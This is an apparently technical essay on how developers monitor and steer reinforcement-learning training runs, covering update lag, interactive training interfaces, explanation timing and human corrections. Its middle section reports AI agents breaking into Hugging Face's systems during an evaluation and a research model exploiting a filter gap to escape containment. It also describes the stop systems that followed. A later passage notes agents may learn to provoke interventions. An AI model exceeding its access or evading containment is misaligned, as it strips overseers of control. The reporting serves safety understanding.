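Even a well-chosen change may seem to have no effect at first. Take the simplest possible case, an agent with one state and one action that pays a reward of 1 at every step. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The value of the state is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The developer now doubles the reward, so the correct value becomes 20. Each update changes the agent's estimate V as follows:

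V ← V + 0.1 (2 + 0.9V − V) = V + 0.01 (20 − V)

Each update closes only 1% of the gap, even with a learning rate of 0.1, because the agent calculates its target partly from its own old estimate. The first update takes V from 10 to 10.1. It takes 69 updates to halve the gap and 459 to reduce it to a hundredth of its original size.

A developer who checks after ten updates will see a value of 10.96 and may decide the change was too weak. If they double the reward again, the estimate passes 20 after another 38 updates and keeps climbing towards 40.

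More generally, each update in this example closes a share α(1 − γ) of the gap. With γ at 0.99, halving the gap takes 693 updates to a single entry, which may take far more training steps. A drone that hovers in one place makes 459 updates to an entry in less than a quarter of an episode. If it updates the entry only once every hundred steps, 459 updates take 45,900 steps, more than twice the length of the run. Neural networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because one update shifts the estimates for many states, but those that learn from their own earlier estimates lag in a similar way.

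DQN's replay buffer adds further delay. The buffer stores past experience, from which the algorithm draws random samples for training. Suppose it holds 10,000 steps, each with the reward the agent received. When the developer doubles the reward from 1 to 2, every stored step still has the old reward. After 1,000 more steps, a tenth of the buffer is new. The average reward in the samples is then 1.1, so the estimate moves toward 11 instead of 20. Replacing all the old rewards takes 10,000 steps.

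The developer could empty the buffer, but that would also throw away accurate information about how the environment responds. Recalculating the stored rewards is better, if the buffer contains enough information to do so. Recalculation doesn't help after a change to the environment, because the stored outcomes are then out of date too. Changing the learning rate or exploration rate causes no such problem in DQN, which can learn from experience that an older policy gathered. PPO normally discards its data after each round of updates, so it has no old data to clear.

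Reward decomposition lets an agent respond to new reward weights before it retrains. An agent that learns separate Q-values for phones and energy can double the energy values and act on the new totals at the next step. These totals are approximate, because each component still estimates future rewards for the drone's behavior under the old weights. But if the components were accurate for the old policy, choosing the action with the highest new total gives a policy at least as good as the old one under the new reward.

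### Pausing, rolling back and stopping

A pause gives the developer time to work out which of the other actuators to use. In a simulator, the only drawback is the delay, because the environment stops too. Real drones would stay in the air during a pause and need a safe policy to follow.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint suits a sudden collapse, such as a policy that worked an hour ago and now fails everywhere. The checkpoint should include the replay buffer as well as the agent and its optimizer, or the agent may keep learning from the experience that caused the collapse. Even a complete rollback restores the conditions that led to the collapse, so the developer usually combines it with another change, such as a lower learning rate.

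Developers also interrupt runs for reasons unrelated to how well the agent is learning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. It restarted the large run on 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026), but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

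Pausing training would not by itself have changed the models' behaviour. OpenAI also described a change to the objective, saying it was improving its reward models, the programs that score behaviour during training, to discourage unsafe actions. OpenAI did not say in either post whether the paused runs resumed from checkpoints, or how the interruption affected what the models learned.

OpenAI had difficulty stopping a run quickly. Under rules it announced in August, staff were expected to pause any activity with a top-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the filter restricting its internet access and used the gap to reach an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged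 the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents search for ways out of the restricted environments.

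The company has also built a central stop system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. This also stops the supply of new experience for reinforcement learning, which a language model gathers by generating output. NDTV explains that each job's inference software, which runs the model, must check with Control Room before generating output, so a stop does not depend on the job responding to an instruction. But the 35 seconds begin only once someone or something has decided to intervene. In September, according to OpenAI's account in NDTV, part of the trouble was confusion over whether the run should stop at all.

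People at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating options that included a longer interruption, a halt to training still more advanced models, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises an Axios report of 24 November. Neither company had announced such a halt for its whole next generation of models.

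## How should the interface between developer and training run work?

Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues (2022) built a first version of level 3 of their four-level roadmap, the level at which people use explanations to decide when and how to intervene. In *History-Aware Explanations*, they added it to the simulated data-copying network from their earlier work. That network adapts while it runs, but it is not an agent in training. The design is still a useful starting point because it combines the system's history, explanations and controls in one interface.

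### Explanations and controls in one layer

Many self-adaptive systems follow a loop called MAPE-K, in which the system monitors its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it. All four stages share a store of knowledge. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues added a layer with three components to this loop.

The filter and explanation components store the system's history and answer queries about it, much as ETeMoX does. The history also distinguishes the system's decisions from people's. The feedback component contains the actuators, which let a person change the system's priorities or its algorithm's parameters at the planning stage, or choose a particular action at the execution stage.

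The test set targets for how well the network should meet three goals: 0.8 for low cost, 0.9 for reliability and 0.75 for performance. The system's initial preferences favoured the cheaper of two network layouts. A series of packet losses began at time slice 324 of 1,000, and reliability stayed mostly below its target from then on. The system kept choosing the cheaper layout because its preferences had not changed.

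At slice 646, a developer who had seen this history considered giving reliability a higher priority. The interface displayed a short text about how much difference the change could make, and the developer then raised the priority with a "+" button. Average reliability met its target again, while cost and performance got slightly worse but still met their targets. By then the fault had lasted 322 slices, almost a third of the simulation.

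The test shows that the three components work together, but it was a single simulated run, and only the network's own developers evaluated the interface. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues compared the periods before and after the intervention but had no parallel run in which nobody intervened, so some of the recovery could be due to fewer packet losses.

The network also responds faster than a training run. It uses Bayesian learning to estimate how well it is meeting its goals, and it chooses a layout repeatedly, so a new priority can affect the next choice.

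### Who may use the controls

The 2022 interface makes its controls fully available only when the operator has the opportunity, willingness and capability to use them. In the test, opportunity meant that the developer was monitoring the system from a workstation and had access to the controls. Willingness required high confidence, attention and stamina, and low stress. Capability required a lot of experience and available support. If an operator does not meet these conditions, the system should give a warning and not make the requested change.

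Parra-Ullauri and colleagues set all nine values to the ideal, so they did not test how the interface works for a tired or inexperienced operator. A real interface would also need a way to measure how stressed or attentive its operator is.

The model comes from research on computer security. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, brought it into research on self-adaptation, but they used it to predict how training and fatigue affect whether a person will attempt a task, how long it will take and how likely it is to succeed. A system can use these predictions to decide whether to involve a person at all.

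One example is software that collects data from devices at renewable energy plants and sometimes needs more processing capacity. A human operator adds capacity slowly but can redistribute all the devices. An automatic procedure is faster but can only assign new devices to the added capacity, so it uses resources less efficiently. The better option depends partly on how quickly and reliably the operator works.

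It would make sense to set different conditions for different controls in a training run. A strict test may suit changes to the reward function, because a tired developer may choose the wrong reward weight, which could redirect the whole run. The same test would be harmful on the pause button, since an unnecessary pause does little harm to a simulated run.

### A common protocol for live training

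Interactive Training 2, by Zhang and colleagues, is an interface for changing live training runs, including reinforcement learning runs. The developer first registers the settings and actions that the training program will expose. A setting, such as the learning rate, has a name, a data type, a plain-language description, functions for reading and changing its value, and optionally a range and a step size. An action is a command, such as running an evaluation or saving a checkpoint. For the Countdown task, the settings included the learning rate, the clipping range, the entropy bonus and the difficulty of the problems.

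Controllers, which may be people, scripts or language models, all send requests in the same format to a single queue. Each request includes the action, its details, its source, an identifier and the time. Requests can arrive at any moment, but the program applies them only at control points, which the developer places in the training loop. At each control point, the system takes the following steps:

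1. It records the latest measurements.
2. It runs any automated controllers that are due, for example every 100 steps.
3. It takes the waiting requests from the queue.
4. It carries out each request, adjusting values that are out of range, and records the result in a journal.
5. If the run is paused, it waits for a request to resume or stop.

Every accepted change takes effect at a control point, before the next training step begins. Otherwise, a request could change a reward weight halfway through a batch of experience, and the agent would learn from a mixture of old and new rewards.

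Zhang and colleagues trace one request through the system. They were training BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. At 6:01:46, a language model acting as controller sent a request to save a checkpoint. The queue gave the request an identifier, and at the next control point the program ran its own saving routine. The journal recorded that the routine had succeeded. Two seconds later, another entry recorded the checkpoint, saved at step 200 with an evaluation loss of 0.2709. If the routine had failed, the journal would have contained an error message.

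A request to change the learning rate takes the same route. "Success" then means only that the program changed the setting, so the developer still has to check whether the change improved learning.

The 2025 version, also by Zhang and colleagues, already let people change optimizer settings, update the training data and load earlier checkpoints during a run. However, it offered a fixed list of commands and worked only with Hugging Face's Trainer. In the 2026 version, developers can register their own settings and place control points in their own training loops. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where the loop also gathers experience and many programs are custom-made.

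The earlier version also kept a separate queue for each type of command, so a developer who asked to save a checkpoint and then lower the learning rate could, in principle, have seen the two happen in reverse. The single queue avoids this. The new journal is also more complete than the earlier version's log of commands and checkpoint branches. It records requests, results, measurements, checkpoints and the controllers' plans in one sequence.

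Interactive Training 2 displays measurements of the run and the reasoning of its language-model controller, but it still lacks half of the original proposal because it does not explain why the agent being trained prefers one action to another. A developer could run a tool such as ETeMoX alongside it, but this would introduce the problems of delay and interpretation discussed below.

### What to show and when to interrupt

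Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, lists what an automated planner should explain, including its goal, the plan it chose, the expected results, the reasonable alternatives and why it rejected them, and the consequences of changing the priorities. Developers most need the last of these for steering. In the drone example, the control for the energy penalty could include a note that doubling the penalty would make the drone stay where it is. The note would have to make clear that this prediction is based on the drone's current estimates, which further training will change.

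Besides the latest estimates, the 2022 interface showed averages over the whole run so far, which are slow to reveal a new fault. Suppose the drones connect 500 phones per step for 10,000 steps and then only 400. After another 1,000 steps, the average over the whole run is still 491, while the average over the last 1,000 steps is 400.

Few developers want to watch a training run's metrics constantly. Practitioners cited in *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022) prefer people to be "on the loop", because people who take part in every adaptation become a bottleneck. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) describes one way to limit interruptions, the MAB-EX loop (monitor, analyse, build, explain). The system builds an explanation only if someone needs one, and presents it in a separate step so that a developer and a domain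 expert can receive different versions. *A Probabilistic Model for Personality Trait Focused Explainability* adds that people may also differ in how much explanation they benefit from, and how often.

An interface can also warn people before asking for a decision. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37* describes work at Carnegie Mellon University on preparatory notices, which give operators time to understand the context of a coming task. The researchers developed a method for calculating when to send a notice and in what form. In a training run, the interface might first notify the developer that the reward has stopped rising, then ask for a decision if the reward is still flat an episode later.

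### When an explanation is worth the wait

An explanation can help a developer choose the right remedy, but the agent may keep learning the wrong thing while the developer reads it. *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) describes explanations by their content, effect and cost, which includes the delay and the possibility that the person will make a bad judgement. The paper uses a probabilistic model to work out whether giving an explanation would benefit the system overall.

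*Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the approach with a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with traffic. An operator who waits for an explanation may understand the situation better but act too late. *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the framework on a realistic industrial control system.

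For a training run, a much simpler calculation conveys the idea. Let p₀ be the developer's chance of choosing the right remedy without the explanation, and p₁ the chance with it. Let G be the number of training steps that the right remedy saves compared with the wrong one. The explanation takes d seconds, during which the agent trains at v steps per second. If those steps are wasted, the explanation is worth waiting for when

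(p₁ − p₀) · G > v · d

Suppose the developer cannot tell whether a drone is exploring too little or losing its phones to the other drone. An explanation raises their chance of choosing the right remedy from 60% to 90%. The right choice saves 10,000 steps, so the explanation saves 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000 steps on average. If training runs at 100 steps per second, the developer should wait no longer than 30 seconds for it.

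A query that takes 43 seconds, about as long as ETeMoX needed for the average reward over its full history, would be too slow. A query over a thinned record might take five seconds, or only 500 steps. It would be the better choice even if it raised the developer's chance of being right to only 70%, because that improvement is worth 1,000 steps.

The result changes if the developer can pause the run, because the agent then wastes no steps. It also changes if the steps taken during the wait are partly useful, as when the agent is learning slowly but in the right direction.

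A misleading explanation can make p₁ smaller than p₀, and then it is not worth having even if it arrives immediately. The main difficulty in practice is that developers don't know these probabilities. They could estimate them from past runs, or from experiments in which people diagnose known faults with and without explanations.

### Acting on old information

If the run continues during the query, the answer is out of date when it arrives. At an assumed 100 training steps per second, the answer to a 43-second query describes the agent as it was 4,300 steps earlier. For the drones, that is more than two episodes of 2,000 steps.

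Suppose the developer starts the query at step 6,000, at the end of the third episode. The answer arrives at step 10,300. The developer takes 20 seconds to read it and choose a higher exploration rate, then submits the request at step 12,300. If the program has a control point every 100 steps, the change takes effect within one more second. The drone then has at most 7,700 steps left to find the stadium, instead of the 14,000 the developer hoped for. More frequent control points would hardly help, since nearly all the delay comes from running the query and from the developer reading the answer and choosing a rate.

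The diagnosis may also no longer be correct. By step 12,300, the drone may have found the stadium by chance, and more exploration would pull it away. An interface should therefore show the step each explanation describes next to the current step. Before applying a change, it could repeat a quick check, such as whether the drone is still above the car park.

Stale information causes a different problem when several controllers work on the same run. Suppose a developer sees a learning rate of 0.1 and decides to halve it, but a script halves it first. The request "halve the learning rate" would then lower the rate to 0.025, while "set the learning rate to 0.05" would leave it at 0.05, as intended. Specifying a value is safer here, although it can still overwrite a change that the developer didn't know about.

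A developer could avoid both errors by including conditions in the request. For example, the developer could request a learning rate of 0.05 only if the current rate is still 0.1 and the run has not passed step 11,000. The program would check both conditions at the control point and reject the request if either failed.

Interactive Training 2 deals with only part of this problem. Its training loop waits while the language-model controller decides what to do, so the information stays current but the hardware may be idle. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot yet handle a response that arrives after training has moved on. Its requests already include a timestamp, which a developer could use to reject old ones.

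### Limits on values and step sizes

Interactive Training 2 lets developers set a range for each numerical setting. If a request falls outside the range, the system uses the nearest permitted value. This prevents impossible values but can still cause harm. In one of the code examples, the learning rate may be between 0 and 0.01. A developer who means to enter 0.00002 but types 0.2 would get 0.01, which is 500 times too high. It would be safer to reject the request and ask for a new value. If the system does adjust a value, it should report the value it applied.

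A range also doesn't prevent sudden jumps within it. In the 2025 version, the language-model controller could only double the learning rate, halve it or leave it unchanged at each decision, so one mistake could change the rate by no more than a factor of two. However, large corrections take longer this way. The learning rate in that experiment started at 0.005, and lowering it to about 0.00001, the starting value in the researchers' ordinary run, would take nine halvings.

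The "+" and "−" buttons in the 2022 interface also limit how much a developer can change at once. They let people adjust priorities without knowing how the algorithm represents them. But small steps can encourage a developer to press again before the first change has taken effect. The interface could prevent this by locking a setting for a set number of updates after each change, while leaving the pause and stop controls available.

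Limits on individual settings don't make every combination safe. A high learning rate and a wide clipping range may each be harmless but together cause the policy to change too quickly. Zhang and colleagues say value limits and permissions cannot guarantee safe actions, and high-stakes uses also need approval gates, resource budgets and rollback rules.

### Previews and branches

The 2022 interface could describe how important a change was likely to be before the developer made it. A text preview is harder to write for a training run, because nobody can calculate in advance what the agent will learn. The developer can instead try the change on a copy of the run.

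The 2025 version of Interactive Training uses branches to let developers compare training with and without a change from the same starting point. When a developer loads an earlier checkpoint, the system can start a new branch with its own history and checkpoints. The dashboard displays the branches together.

The developer could preview a higher exploration rate by copying the drone's training run at step 6,000 and continuing both copies for 2,000 steps, raising the rate in only one. If the changed copy connects more phones, the developer can keep it and discard the other. The preview takes 2,000 extra steps. However, more exploration usually lowers the reward at first, so a short preview might lead the developer to reject a change that would have helped later. Briefly turning exploration off in both copies would allow a fairer comparison of the policies they have learned.

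One pair is not enough to rule out chance. The developer might run five pairs with different random seeds, but these would take 20,000 steps in total, as many as the original run, so the developer would have to save such comparisons for important decisions. Branches are also much easier to create in a simulator, which the developer can copy along with the agent, than with real drones.

### Attributing an effect to a change

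Without a parallel branch, a developer can only compare the run before and after the change, which is weak evidence because an agent in training tends to improve anyway.

Several changes in quick succession make the problem worse. In the Countdown experiment, the language-model controller took 228 successful actions over seven rounds, or about 33 per round and one for every three training iterations. The count includes more than changes to settings, so some of these actions may not have affected learning. Even so, the effects of one change would often have overlapped with those of the next.

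The journal shows the order of events, which helps rule out some explanations. If the reward started to rise before a request took effect, the request did not cause the rise. But the journals Zhang and colleagues released do not include measurements for every step, so other researchers cannot trace in detail what followed each action.

A developer can more easily tell what a change did by changing one setting at a time and deciding beforehand which measurement should respond, and by when. If a drone explores too little and the developer raises its exploration rate, the number of different positions it visits should rise almost immediately, but the number of connected phones may take several episodes to improve. If the number of positions doesn't change, the new rate may not have taken effect. If it rises but the number of connected phones still doesn't improve, too little exploration may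 not have been the problem.

### Keeping people accountable

Both interfaces record where each intervention came from. In Interactive Training 2, only people, not language models, may take destructive actions or change the configuration of the language-model controller. This prevents the controller from, for example, changing how often the system consults it.

The record also matters for reproducing a result, because two developers watching the same run may intervene differently. The 2025 version therefore logs all interventions so that someone else can replay them. For an accurate replay, the log has to include the training step at which each change took effect, not just the time of day, since a faster computer would have reached a later step by then. The random seeds and software also need to match.

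A list of changes does not show why people made them. The language-model controller routinely writes its plans into the journal. People can add notes, but a developer trying to rescue a run may not stop to write one. Months later, a colleague might see that someone doubled the energy penalty at step 12,300 and not know why. The interface could reduce this problem by automatically saving the explanation the developer had open, along with the step it described.

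## Do explanations and controls help the people who use them?

Researchers have tested explanations and controls with people, but in separate experiments. In some, people study explanations of an agent they cannot change. In others, they teach an agent or take over from a robot while it learns, usually without an explanation of its behavior. A developer steering training has to both interpret explanations and intervene, so each kind of experiment tests only part of the task.

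### Understanding an agent without changing it

Two user studies most closely match the developer's situation. Metzger and colleagues asked 54 software engineers to use XRL-DINE, the dashboard that splits an agent's values by reward component and marks noteworthy decisions, to answer questions about an agent. Bouchoucha and colleagues had 15 practitioners examine a faulty training program, first by hand and then with RLExplorer's warnings.

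| | XRL-DINE | RLExplorer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Random guessing | The same people, earlier, without the tool |
| Accuracy | 76% of answers correct, against 21% | 3.13 faults found, against 0.87 |
| Time | 77 seconds per question | 216 seconds per fault, against 427 |
| Confidence in the answers | Not measured | Not measured |
| Felt usefulness | 64% of ratings positive, 15% negative | 86% strongly willing to use it in future |

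The XRL-DINE study used the simulated web application from the tool's first demonstration. Participants saw 21 recorded steps and answered eight single-choice questions about why the system was in a particular state, why the agent had made a decision, or which goal it was pursuing. Metzger and colleagues withheld the reward function, so participants had to work out the agent's priorities from the dashboard.

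Scores on individual questions ranged from 61% to 94%. The two lowest, 61% and 63%, were for questions about why the agent made a decision and what it might have done instead. These questions also took longer than average, at about two minutes and a minute and a half. This matters for steering because a developer needs this information before changing a reward weight.

The comparison with guessing is weak because developers without the XRL-DINE dashboard still have logs and reward curves. Metzger and colleagues decided against a control group on the grounds that people without XRL-DINE would have had no realistic chance of answering correctly. But some of the questions, such as those that depend on telling the agent's decisions apart from actual changes to the system, look answerable from a log.

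A control group is also practical. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), participants watched three agents play the video game Amidar, with or without explanations. They then judged whether each agent was acceptable and predicted how it would perform from still images of the game. People can attempt both tasks without an explanation, so researchers can measure what the explanation adds.

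The 2024 journal version of Metzger and colleagues' study had 73 participants and added a control group that could not use XRL-DINE. It also asked participants how confident they were in their answers. This matters for steering because a developer who is sure of a wrong diagnosis is more likely to act on it. The 76% in the table comes from the earlier study, which had no control group, so it measures how well people do with the dashboard but not how much the dashboard helps.

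Even that figure may be somewhat too high, because another 23 people began the questionnaire without finishing it, and they may have found it harder than those who finished. Of the 54 who finished, only 22 correctly answered all the control questions about the application and the dashboard, and those 22 scored 82% on the main tasks. Most participants were students or researchers, and only 11% worked in industry, although Metzger and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between people with different jobs or degrees.

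The paper also misstates one of its results. Participants gave 0.67 correct answers per minute, or about one every minute and a half, but the paper describes this as a little over two-thirds of a minute per correct answer.

### Finding faults with a tool's help

The RLExplorer study did have a baseline. Bouchoucha and colleagues put five faults into a program that trained a DQN agent to balance a pole on a cart. The 15 participants had 15 minutes to find the faults by hand, then 10 more minutes with the tool. Six found nothing by hand, and nobody found all five. With RLExplorer, everyone found at least one more, and by the end seven had found all five.

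The effect was large. A randomly chosen participant's fault count with the tool is higher than a randomly chosen count without it about 91% of the time. But participants always used the tool second, after spending 15 minutes reading the code. That experience would have made the remaining faults easier to find, but participants had already found the most obvious ones, which would have made the second stage harder. Bouchoucha and colleagues tried to limit the advantage of having already read the code by giving everyone the same introduction and allowing less time with the tool. Neither measure separates the effect of the tool from the effect of going second. They could have separated the two by having half the participants start with RLExplorer and giving each participant a different program in each stage.

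Two other features of the test made it easier than ordinary debugging. The researchers marked where the faults were, so participants only had to work out what was wrong at each place. RLExplorer also had checks aimed at most of these faults. In the earlier test on programs from Stack Overflow, it failed to diagnose two faults, and it had no specific check for either.

A developer could correct only one of the five faults, an exploration rate that fell too quickly, with an ordinary control during the run. Two others involved DQN's target network, a second copy of its neural network that DQN updates only occasionally and uses to calculate the values it learns towards. In one, the program never updated this copy, and in the other it used the copy to choose actions. A developer would have to correct the code to fix either one. The remaining two faults gave the networks poor starting values, for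 which the obvious remedy is to restart training. So most of what participants learned from RLExplorer would have helped them stop and restart training, and the study did not ask them to repair the program or check whether the agent then learned better.

### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Participants in both studies mostly liked the tools. In the XRL-DINE study, 72% of responses to the statement that the dashboard would make their job easier were positive. Ratings of its ease of use were lower, at 53% positive and 28% negative, and almost a third of participants expected to have trouble learning to operate it. Participants who tried RLExplorer praised its warnings but asked for summaries and web pages. One valued its live plots because they showed how learning was going even when a warning might be false.

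Users' ratings of explanations are worth collecting because developers will ignore a tool they dislike, but they can't replace a test of understanding because people may be satisfied with an explanation they have misread. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested understanding with a series of prediction tasks, then asked its 81 online participants to rate the explanations for qualities such as completeness, usefulness and trust. The study also compared its method with other displays, including a heatmap of the values the agent had learned. This is a harder test than a comparison with no explanation, and closer to the choice a developer faces when picking a tool.

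An explanation can also be easy to understand but wrong about the agent. The first design rule in *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) is that an explanation should truthfully reflect the algorithm's reasoning, and the second is that it should be easy to follow.

### How long understanding takes

The times in these studies limit which runs a person can steer without pausing them. At the 100 training steps per second assumed earlier, a drone's whole run of 20,000 steps lasts 200 seconds. If an engineer needs 77 seconds to answer one question with XRL-DINE, training advances 7,700 steps in that time. Finding one fault with RLExplorer took 216 seconds on average, which is longer than the whole run.

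In a run that lasts a day, 216 seconds is 0.25% of the time, so a developer could answer many such questions before the delay mattered. The studies therefore support steering long runs, or runs that the developer can pause, more than steering short ones. But both groups knew there was something to find. In practice, a developer also has to notice that a run needs attention, and neither study measured how long that takes.

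### Teaching an agent during training

Much of the research on helping trainers is about the information people give the agent. In an early example, Thomaz and colleagues let people give rewards in anticipation of what the agent should do next, and point out which object a reward referred to (described in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021).

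Guan and colleagues developed this idea in a method called EXPAND, in which people explain their judgements to the agent. Every few episodes, the program selects a stretch of the agent's recent behaviour for a trainer to review. The trainer labels actions as good or bad and picks out the objects in the image that matter for the decision. Ordinary object-detection and tracking software then marks the regions containing those objects, so the trainer doesn't have to draw them by hand.

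The labels change the agent's Q-values directly. Suppose a drone's Q-values are 60 for flying east and 45 for staying, and the trainer labels staying as good. The label implies that staying should be the best action, so the method treats the gap of 15 as an error and trains the network to close it. If the trainer instead labels flying east as bad, the method lowers the value of flying east to a set margin below the value of staying. With a margin of 5, the target is 40 and the error is 20.

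The program uses the marked regions to make copies of the image in which everything else is blurred. It trains the network on these copies as well as the original, and penalises the network when their Q-values differ. If the trainer has marked the drone and the crowd, for example, the network learns to ignore the colour of the car park's roof.

On five tasks (a simple taxi game and four Atari games), EXPAND needed over 30% fewer human signals and less experience of the environment. These results show how efficiently the agent learns from feedback, but not whether trainers understood the agent any better, because the trainers gave the explanations to the agent.

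Trainers may still need to understand the agent to give useful feedback, depending on what the feedback means. Guan and colleagues contrast how two methods, EXPAND and COACH, interpret the feedback "good". In EXPAND, it means that an action is right whatever the agent's current policy, so a trainer can judge the action by looking only at the situation. In COACH, it means that the action was better than what the agent currently tends to do, so the trainer also needs to know how the agent usually behaves. A runtime explanation could provide that information.

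Labels of the first kind also go out of date. A landing that was good for an agent early in training may be poor for the same agent 5,000 steps later, so the program can't safely keep reusing the old label.

### Taking over from a robot

People supervising a robot can correct it more directly, by taking over with a hand controller when it gets stuck. The learning algorithm stores the corrected movements with the rest of the robot's experience. Luo and colleagues built a well-known system of this kind, HIL-SERL, in 2025. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) credits it with strong results on real robots and uses its training method to study when people intervene and how good their corrections are.

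Eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, such as lifting an object. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them. The participants watched the robot from two camera angles but received no explanation of its decisions.

To judge the corrections, Teegavarapu and colleagues separately trained a reference agent for each task. Its value function, V*, estimates how close the robot is to success from any state, so they could compare each human action with the robot's own choice and with the best available action.

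Researchers who simulate human supervisors often assume that people step in when the robot makes a bad move. The data didn't support this. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not someone intervened. People tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress for a while. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple model in which a person is likely to intervene if

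V*(now) − V*(k steps ago) < δ

where k is the length of the period and δ is the least progress the person will tolerate. The model also allows for some randomness, so people occasionally step in without a stall or let one pass.

| Predictor of interventions | Share of predictions that were right | Share of interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Bad latest action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
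| Chance | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The model based on stalled progress did best on held-out data, though more than four out of five of its predictions were still wrong. It describes a general tendency and can't predict when a particular person will act.

### How good the corrections were

The corrections were often poor. After an average human correction, reaching the goal would take 3.16 times as many steps as after the best action. For demonstrations that people recorded in advance, the ratio was 1.91. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over.

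Even so, the corrections helped slightly more often than not. The human action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant.

These figures probably understate what people contributed. The reference agent had learned its own way of doing each task, so a person who preferred to grasp an object from the other side might get a low score for a sensible plan. Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs of this, since the trained robots and their supervisors often preferred different actions in the same situation despite having similar success rates of roughly 70–80%. The controls were also simplified, so people could move the gripper but not rotate it. People usually took over when the robot was already in trouble, whereas a demonstration starts from a normal position.

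### Learning from imperfect corrections

If people's corrections are unreliable, an agent that copies them closely will learn their mistakes. Q-OIL, the algorithm that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, treats a correction mainly as a hint about where to explore. Whenever a person is in control, the robot receives a small bonus on top of its normal reward. As the robot improves and people step in less often, the bonus matters less and the robot again learns mainly from its normal reward.

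The bonus could teach the robot to get stuck so that someone would rescue it. In Q-learning and related methods, a reward raises the value of the states that lead up to it. If the bonus is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the state just before a one-step takeover would gain 0.45, and the state before that 0.405. By comparison, if reaching the goal brings a reward of 1, that reward would be worth only about 0.12 from 20 steps away.

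Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two sets of Q-values. The first, Q_task, learns from the normal reward alone. The second, Q_opt, includes the bonus but uses the first set to value everything that comes afterwards:

target for Q_task = r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

target for Q_opt = r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The robot improves its policy using Q_opt. Since the bonus never enters Q_task, it raises the value of the corrections without raising the value of the failures that led to them. In a test on a small grid that used a single set of values instead, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal.

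Developers who steer training may run into a similar problem. If a program adds a reward each time a developer intervenes, the agent may learn to provoke interventions. Changing a setting such as the learning rate doesn't carry this risk in the same form, because it gives the agent no extra reward.

### Comparing ways to use a correction

Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger, which trains the robot to imitate the corrections, made some progress but relied too heavily on corrections. HIL-SERL, which stores corrections with the other experience and gives them no bonus, failed to learn within the 8,000 steps allowed for one task and the 12,000 allowed for the other. These training runs were very short, so the result doesn't contradict HIL-SERL's success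 elsewhere.

The ranking also depended on the supervisor's skill. Imitation was competitive with Q-OIL when the simulated supervisor never failed at the task, but Q-OIL's advantage grew as the supervisor got worse. A method that works well with an expert operator may therefore work less well with an ordinary one.

In tests on a physical robot arm, one person supervised all the training on three tasks. Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than the other methods', with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also tested Q-OIL on two tasks for a two-armed robot, starting from a pretrained model that converts images and instructions into movements. They compared it with the strongest alternative, which combined imitation and reinforcement learning.

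| | Imitation and reinforcement learning | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket: success | 0% | 50% |
| Same task: share of training under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube: success | 30% | 70% |
| Same task: share of training under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The backpack result comes from 30 attempts per method, but the coffee result comes from only ten per method. The difference in the coffee result, seven successes against three, could easily be due to chance.

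These comparisons show that some ways of using human corrections work better than others. But none of them included a robot that learned without corrections, so they can't show how much the supervisors' help improved learning or whether it justified their time.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that simulated supervisors can give misleading results. Random interventions made the HIL-SERL method look better, while interventions in response to bad moves made imitation look better. Only the simulation based on stalled progress produced the same ranking of the six methods as the real participants. Researchers who test steering tools with a scripted developer could easily have the same problem.

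### From operators to developers

A robot operator and a developer both watch an agent learn and decide when to step in. The operator replaces one movement and sees the effect at once, whereas a developer's change may take thousands of steps to show an effect. If experienced operators improve on the robot's choice only 52–70% of the time, there is little reason to assume that developers will do much better with slower, less direct feedback. It is safer to treat a developer's change as a guess to test on a branch of the run.

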